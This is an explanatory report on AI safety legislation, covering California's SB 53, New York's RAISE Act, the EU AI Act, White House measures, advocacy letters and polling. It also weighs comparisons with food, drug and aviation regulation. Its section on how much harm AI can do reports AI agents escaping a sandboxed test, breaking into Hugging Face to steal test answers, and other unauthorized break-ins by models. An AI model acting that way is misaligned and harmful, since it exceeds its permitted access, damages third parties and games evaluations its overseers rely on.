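# Asking legislators for AI safety standards: the case for and against binding rules, and how citizens make contact

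## Which rules bind AI developers today, and how a law gets made

AI safety standards are requirements that an AI developer must meet to limit serious harm, such as testing a model before release or reporting dangerous incidents to a public authority. The debate centres on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead that group in the United States. Advocates want legislatures to make standards compulsory, as they did for food, drugs and aircraft, and urge citizens to ask their representatives for such laws. Opponents doubt that lawmakers can write good standards, or fear that the rules will slow innovation and shrink American companies' lead over Chinese rivals. At the end of 2026, the legal requirements already in place depend heavily on where a company does business.

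A binding rule is a legal requirement that a government can enforce with penalties, orders or the loss of permission to operate. Licensing, the strictest common form, requires a product or company to have the government's permission before it may operate. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels a company to keep. But a company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it may still violate consumer-protection law by deceiving its customers.

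Researchers use "superintelligence" for an AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. But on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. In executive documents since then, the phrase means AI of every kind.

### Older laws that already reach AI

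Ordinary law also applies to companies whose product is an AI model. Civil-rights statutes cover an employer who screens job applicants with a discriminatory algorithm, and someone who defrauds people with chatbot-written emails still commits wire fraud. In June 2026 the president told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The statutes he listed, on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, all date from the twentieth century. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* quotes Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart lawyer, who expects further restraints to come partly through existing law, including product liability.

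General law has two main weaknesses as a safety standard. First, it mostly applies after someone has been hurt. That may be tolerable for ordinary consumer products, but it is a poor fit for the harms that most worry safety advocates, who want to prevent even the first case. Second, it often covers the person who misused a model but not its developer. A claimant in a product-liability case must also show that a defect caused the injury, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

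### California, New York and the European Union

The most specific American rules come from two states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a rough proxy for capability) and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

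A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold, and how it protects the model from theft. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single qualifying incident. Qualifying incidents include a model helping with biological or chemical weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control. Before or at each release, the company must also publish a report on the new model that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not retaliate against employees who raise alarms about catastrophic danger.

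Under SB 53, each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer departs from it, so commitments the company made voluntarily become enforceable once published. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach or require official approval before launch. A critic could fairly reply that this rewards companies for writing vague frameworks.

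Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents much sooner than California requires, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind any developer.

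The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though the requirements are lighter for open-source models. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. One accepted way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice.

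These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model after release, but a licensing system would go further by requiring approval before release.

| Law | Main targets | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
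|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, with the same revenue line | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

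For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a single California violation is $1 million, while the European maximum would be around $300 million.

The state laws are also contested. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but this one also directs advisers to seek a federal law that would preempt state ones, meaning it would stop states from making or enforcing their own, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

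### What Washington requires

Congress has passed no law setting safety requirements for frontier models. Newsweek reported in December 2026 that bills on subjects from copyright to "kill switches" were still in committee. Federal policy has instead come from the president, in three steps that differ considerably in legal force.

The earliest was an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with striking hacking abilities. The order instructs federal agencies and imposes no duty on companies. Agencies had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design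 a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. This access period comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", which the government and the company choose together, so it may end well before any public launch. Under section 3(c), these provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

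Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took the much stronger step of applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These controls restrict sending sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Everyone lost access, including Americans, presumably because a public service cannot easily sort its users by nationality. The models became available again on 1 July.

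OpenAI was the next to release a new model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that all this adds up to licensing. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but says the steps together function as one because the executive branch now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. Companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is progressive and openly hostile to this administration, but the description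 has support elsewhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a geopolitical risk assessment, also described a shift towards licensing, but warned instead that it would slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

The label does not fit under the strict definition. No statute or published regulation requires a developer to get permission, and a company could in principle decline to take part. Lawyers writing in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed a permit requirement without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But export controls do have a statutory basis, and the June episode showed that the government can use them to take a model off the market without any licensing law. A developer planning a launch therefore has good reason to act as if it needed approval, regardless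 of the order's text.

The arrangement also lacks features that a licensing statute would normally contain, including a public standard. A White House official told Semafor that the framework was finished by its 1 August deadline, but leading AI companies had not seen its details before a briefing that month, and the administration did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, is suing for information about it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who may see it. Conner proposes that Congress give the executive a temporary power to restrict a dangerous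 model, subject to disclosure and court review. Conner thus opposes the present system but supports a binding rule, which is a common combination in this debate.

The third step was a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" include evaluators from outside each company and an independent check at board level, and the text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", but the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

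The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists what they agreed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

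The remaining commitment is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date, according to White House wording that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to check that models do not get into digital systems in unexpected ways. But the companies set their own minimum standards, and Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that missed every deadline would not be fined under the Accord, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

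### How a bill becomes law, and where one legislator counts

Congress has to pass a bill to turn any of this into federal law. A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces the bill, and other members may add their names as cosponsors, an easy way to show support. The bill then goes to one or more committees that oversee its subject. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never get out of committee. Those that do need a majority in each chamber, and in the Senate they usually need 60 of 100 votes first to end debate. The House and Senate must approve identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

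A legislator's influence over a bill varies greatly with their position. The chair of the committee responsible for a bill can kill it by never scheduling it. A member of that committee can question witnesses, propose amendments and cast one of a few dozen votes. Party leaders decide most of what reaches the floor, although 218 House members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition. Any senator can slow a bill by refusing the unanimous consent that the Senate relies on for routine business. A member with none of these positions can still introduce a bill, cosponsor one, or try to attach its text to legislation that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence bill.

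A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by its end lapse. AI bills still pending in December will need to be reintroduced under new numbers after the 120th Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will hold the majority in both chambers, so most of these bills will also need the attention of a new committee chair.

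## Who is calling for AI safety standards, and what polls show

Company executives, researchers, senators and most of the American public say they want limits on advanced AI, but they disagree about which limits. Some want to require developers to disclose more about their models. Others want outside experts to test models before release, the whole industry to slow down, or governments to ban superintelligence. A staffer who reads a message "in favour of AI safety" cannot tell which of these the writer means.

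| Date | Who | What they asked for | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 30,000 signatories of the "pause letter" | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | AI labs, with governments to step in if they refused |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | That the world treat extinction risk from AI as a priority | Nobody in particular |
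| October 2025 | More than 100,000 signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition on developing superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | Nobody in particular |
| July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | Tools that would make it possible to slow AI development worldwide | The US government |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic | That colleagues rethink their work | Staff of AI companies |
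| August to December 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders, joined in September by Representative Greg Casar | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | AI companies first, then Congress |

Only Sanders and Casar attached their demand to a particular bill.

### Calls before 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, organized the pause letter about a week after GPT-4 came out. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. No leading company paused, and four months later Musk announced his own AI company. The signatories also wanted outside audits, a dedicated regulator and liability for harm caused by AI. Those requests drew much less attention than the pause, though they are closer to what most advocates of safety standards want now.

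The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, followed in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement named no policy, so signing did not commit them to supporting one.

In 2024, a much smaller group of thirteen current and former AI company employees asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns about serious risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California's SB 53 now legally requires large developers to provide part of this protection.

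The Future of Life Institute also organized the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. It does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met or who would enforce the ban.

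### What AI company employees asked for in July 2026

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* carries unusual weight because its signatories work at the companies building the models. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the whole field, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

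A copy of the letter that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, as Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development*. In an early tally that Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn. The great majority of staff did not sign, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

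The letter's wording was a compromise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called it "softpedaling" because phrases such as "emerging risks" can refer to a hacking incident or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but defended it as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Constituents who cite the letter should be careful not to overstate it, because a well-briefed staffer would notice. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a petition to Congress from September, describes the employees as urging the government to "pace the frontier", but they had asked only for the means to do so later.

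Companies can also support safety in general while opposing a rule that would affect them. Four days before the employees' letter, Microsoft and many other technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent federal limits imposed in the name of safety. It eventually had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed it and also supported the employees' letter.

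State lawmakers went further than the employees in early September. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead sponsors of what they consider the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, which implies that they do not think the transparency laws they wrote are enough.

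### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon posted shortly after both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

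Coxon called on colleagues to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He was not promoting a named bill, but other people soon used his words to campaign for one.

His testimony is useful evidence of what some people inside the companies believe. He also had little to gain from it financially. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before any of his equity vested, or became his to keep. That makes his sincerity easier to accept, but it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right.

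He also wrote that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Fortune (2026), offers some independent support for the general worry. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But the survey covered the wider field, and its figures do not support a deadline of 2030.

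Attention on this scale did not automatically lead to political action. The Resistbot petition, which opens with Coxon's warning, had 233 signers in mid-September. It was only one petition, and people may well have contacted Congress in other ways, but the gap between 233 signers and 100 million views is a reason not to treat views as support.

### Sanders's demand for a pause

In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to stop building machines that people cannot control and warning that he would introduce legislation if they did not (Washington Examiner, *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*, 2026). On 3 September, he and Casar announced the bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place and would permanently ban superintelligence.

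The ban would be broader than its name suggests. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The 2025 statement concerned systems that would significantly outperform all humans at almost everything, so a person could sign it and reasonably think this bill goes too far.

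In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and repeated both demands. He said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The declaration had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Gioino expects him to try again in January.

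The incoming Democratic majority may not support a pause. Representative George Whitesides of California, a Democrat who is helping to launch a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, told Newsweek that doing nothing or banning AI was "a false choice". Amodei has said he would accept a pause if it were verifiable and "truly global", including China, which he thinks is unlikely. He prefers strong regulation in democracies and export controls on chips to hold China back. Support for a pause can therefore mean supporting one now or only under conditions that may never arise.

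### What the polls found

Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 U.S. adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The two figures that advocates quote most are the 91% who said it is very important (74%) or somewhat important (17%) for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and the 74% who trusted the leaders of AI companies "not so much" (29%) or not at all (45%).

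A third result is better evidence of support for binding rules. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development"; 86% were in favour and 9% were against. This question included a specific requirement and a possible drawback, whereas the word "guardrails" could cover anything from a federal licence to a company's own policy.

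More people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. Given four options on pace, 47% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference from its own September poll. All the Quinnipiac interviews took place before the White House Accord, so the poll does not measure whether the accord reassured anyone.

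The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said "too quickly", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans giving that answer. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

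Support also holds up when pollsters describe particular rules. The survey company Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before deployment. About 80% would let the federal government block a risky system, which comes close to licensing. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding proposals when they hear no opposing arguments, and a real bill would have well-funded opponents.

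### Why agreement with a question is not support for a bill

Public support for AI rules depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. When Gallup asked who should create the rules for private companies developing AI, only 54% chose the US government, while 53% said companies should work together on a shared set (people could choose more than one answer). Both a senator with a federal bill and a company executive who thinks the White House Accord is sufficient could cite the 97%. Only the 54% said they want the government to write rules, and they did not specify which ones.

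Results also depend on which alternatives a poll offers. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. The group's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security measures to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The wording favoured the mandatory measures, because their description mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons, while the alternative placed all responsibility on users. The group's other comparison is more informative because both options were restrictive. Voters preferred mandatory measures to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. A legislator could reasonably conclude from this that voters want safety standards and still vote against Sanders's bill.

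Party differences can also appear once a proposal becomes specific. Fox News surveyed 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May and asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence, according to *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). The employees' letter asks for such an international effort. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports another Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

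None of these questions measures how people rank AI safety against other issues. Someone can call AI guardrails very important and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% also agreed that staying ahead of China in AI is important, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how people would rank that against safety. Even voters who put AI first may not know which party to support. AP-NORC found that 23% trust Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

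The November midterms offer stronger evidence that AI can affect how people vote, but most of that evidence concerns data centres rather than safety standards. By Giella's count, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, and Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. But a person can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills and have no view on how OpenAI should test its models. To find out whether safety standards decide votes, pollsters would have to ask people to name their most important issue without prompting, or have them choose between candidates who differ on both AI and other subjects.

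## The argument that AI should be regulated like food, drugs and aircraft

The best-known argument for binding rules compares AI companies with sandwich shops. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the comparison at Davos in January 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, 2026). He said that a health inspector must visit a sandwich shop before it can sell its first sandwich, and that if the inspector finds 53 rats in the kitchen, the shop stays shut. If the owner decided to build superintelligence instead, Tegmark said, no inspection would be required.

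Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician who works on AI safety, used street food to make the same point in *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (Times Union, 2025). A New York vendor needs a licence, a food-safety course and an inspection to sell tacos on the sidewalk, but at the time a company could train a powerful AI model there without writing a safety plan.

Both comparisons rest on the same argument:

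1. Industries that can seriously harm the public must meet safety standards.
2. Advanced AI can seriously harm the public.
3. AI does not differ from those industries in any way that justifies exempting it.
4. Therefore, companies that build advanced AI should have to meet safety standards.

Tegmark wants more than this conclusion supports. He wants an AI counterpart to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before anyone may sell them. Most consumer products in the United States, from furniture to phone apps, go on sale without official approval. To justify an "FDA for AI", an advocate also has to show that AI belongs with the few industries that need approval before they can sell their products.

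### A sandwich shop and an AI developer in San Francisco

San Francisco is a good place to check the comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. Someone opening a sandwich shop in the city must:

- apply for a health permit at least a month before opening
- have at least one certified food safety manager, and food handler cards for almost everyone else who works with food
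- pass a final health inspection and obtain any approvals needed from the Building, Planning and Fire departments
- let inspectors back in after opening, display the result, and close or fix the problem immediately if they find a major violation.

San Francisco's guide, *Get a health permit to open a restaurant*, covers the application and the certificates, and the city's health department, SFDPH, describes the final approvals. Taco carts are not exempt, since the San Francisco Municipal Code requires a certificate of sanitation for a mobile food permit.

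A large frontier developer in the same city has to comply with California's SB 53. Besides publishing a safety framework and release reports and reporting serious incidents, it must:

- review its framework every year
- state in each release report how far outside evaluators took part
- regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
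- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic danger.

No official inspects the developer or approves the model. The city could not add these checks itself, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) stops local governments from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Frontier developers below the law's revenue threshold have much less to publish. Their release reports must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, but need not include risk assessments.

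Tegmark is therefore right that AI developers do not need permission to launch a product. A sandwich shop that fails its inspection cannot open, but a developer with alarming test results can publish them and launch the same day. He is wrong to call AI the only industry that is "completely unregulated", as he did in a CNBC interview quoted by MIT News, because SB 53 is a long and fairly demanding statute.

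An official can close a business without ruining it. In March 2026, San Francisco inspectors cited a sushi restaurant for a vermin infestation, and it got its permit back two days later, according to What Now's *San Francisco Health Inspection Report* (2026). This works well for restaurants because everyone knows what a clean kitchen looks like. When the federal government forced Anthropic's models offline in June, it had no published checklist of what the company had to do to bring them back online.

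The comparison could also mean that sandwich shops have too many rules. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, made this point when he debated Tegmark in late 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. San Francisco officials seem to agree in part. GrowSF's *Restaurant Permits in SF Get Simpler and Smarter* (2025) reports that restaurant owners had complained of contradictory instructions from different inspectors, so in September 2025 the city assigned a single inspector to each application and relaxed some equipment rules. The city still requires a permit and an inspection.

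### How five industries show that they are safe

| Industry | Who must show safety | When | To whom | By what test | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (San Francisco) | The owner | Before opening, then at routine inspections | City health department | Inspection of the kitchen against the state food code | No permit, or closure until the owner fixes the problem |
| Medicines | The manufacturer | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Food and Drug Administration | Laboratory studies and clinical trials | No approval; later, withdrawal from sale |
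| Aircraft | The manufacturer | Before a design enters service, with checks throughout its life | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests against engineering standards | No certificate; later, grounding |
| Nuclear power | The company building or running the plant | Before construction and before operation, then through continuing inspection | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety analysis of the design and site, including estimates of accident risk | No licence; later, shutdown |
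| Frontier AI (California) | The large developer | Before or at release | The public, with some summaries for the state | Tests the company chooses and describes in its own framework | Release can go ahead; up to $1 million per violation for breaking the law or the framework |

The two comparisons that advocates use most, restaurant permits and drug approval, support quite different laws. A restaurant permit covers the kitchen rather than each dish, so similar rules for AI would have officials inspect a developer's security and working practices but not individual models. The FDA reviews each new medicine separately, so AI rules based on drug approval would have officials decide whether each new model could go on sale.

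In the aircraft and nuclear industries, regulators do both. They also rely on risk estimates that AI developers cannot yet produce. The commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 years for severe core damage at a nuclear reactor. Tegmark told Ball that the law makes a nuclear company show that the risk of a meltdown is below that figure, but it is not a legal limit. Engineers can calculate the risk because they know how pumps and valves fail and how often, but nobody can calculate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

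Approval doesn't guarantee safety either. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But the agency could ground every MAX in the country until Boeing fixed the design. No American agency has a comparable power designed for AI models, though export controls served as a crude substitute in June.

### The disasters behind drug and aviation law

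In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavouring. The company did not test whether the mixture was toxic, and no law required it to. By the count in *Elixirs, diluents*, a journal article on the episode, Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 patients, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

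A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been in Congress for five years. By 1937 legislators had settled most of their arguments about it, but the bill had stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). The public outcry pushed it through and also changed its contents, according to the FDA's history. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The act required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

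That law was weaker than today's, because a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. Even so, in the early 1960s FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress then strengthened the law in 1962, requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove that it worked. Thalidomide is arguably a better example for advocates than the elixir, since it shows a reviewer preventing most of a disaster instead of a legislature reacting to one.

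Aviation law has a similar history. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people aboard died. Air traffic controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, so the pilots had to spot each other by eye. Two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, followed in the spring of 1958. That August, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the agency now called the FAA and put civil and military air traffic under one authority.

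But federal officials were certifying aircraft and pilots long before the Grand Canyon collision, under a 1926 law that much of the industry had asked for because a nervous public was reluctant to fly. Legislators can evidently act before a famous disaster, particularly when companies think rules will win them customers.

The histories only partly support advocates' conclusion that Congress should act on AI before people die. In 1937 and 1956, people already knew what the missing precautions were. The drug company could have tested its solvent on animals, and controllers could have tracked the airliners with radar. The disasters created the political will to require these precautions. Some AI risks also have a known remedy, such as better isolation of a model during testing, but researchers are still looking for ways to address others. The drug case does show citizens that a bill that seems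 stuck may still matter, because legislators in a hurry use text that already exists.

Tegmark accepts that learning from mistakes worked well enough for fire and cars. He argues that it stops working when a single mistake would do too much harm, which is why people may not buy hydrogen bombs even if they promise to be careful. Whether his argument applies to AI depends on how much harm AI can do.

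### How much harm AI can do

The best recent evidence is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, got online through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 700 agents joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed unauthorized break-ins by their own models.

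The incident shows that a model can damage an outside company without anyone instructing it to. This supports the claim that AI can do serious harm, at least in computer security. Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not show that AI can kill people on a large scale.

Ball opposed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter safety bill, in 2024 because he doubted that the models of the time were leading towards serious help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and did much better in biology and hacking. Ball changed his mind about those risks and supported SB 53. He still thinks nobody has explained convincingly how AI would cause human extinction, which is largely why he and Tegmark disagree about approval.

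The Hugging Face incident also shows a weakness in the drug comparison. Drug approval controls what a company may sell, but these agents did their damage during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The nuclear industry is a closer match, since a company needs a licence to operate a reactor whether or not it sells any electricity. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which Tegmark mentioned to Ball, are also a closer match because their safety rules cover the research itself.

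### Whether AI is different in a way that matters

Ordinary law already applies to AI companies, which is one argument against regulating them further, but its penalties can come too late to prevent harm. By November 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general had all opened inquiries into the Hugging Face incident. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) urge investigators to examine management's decisions rather than treat the agents as if they had acted on their own. These inquiries may well lead to penalties. But general law also applied to drug companies in 1937, and the maker of the elixir paid a fine only after customers had died. Ball concedes that extreme risks are a classic case for public policy beyond liability. If someone used a model to start a pandemic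 that did $100 trillion in damage, he said, lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the harm uncompensated.

Ball puts more weight on the objection that AI is a general-purpose method. He pointed out that a restaurant uses computers to order its ham, but legislators regulate the restaurant and don't regulate the computers as part of the ham supply. In his view, a rule on AI models is like a rule on transistors, which nobody licenses even though they have contributed to many deaths.

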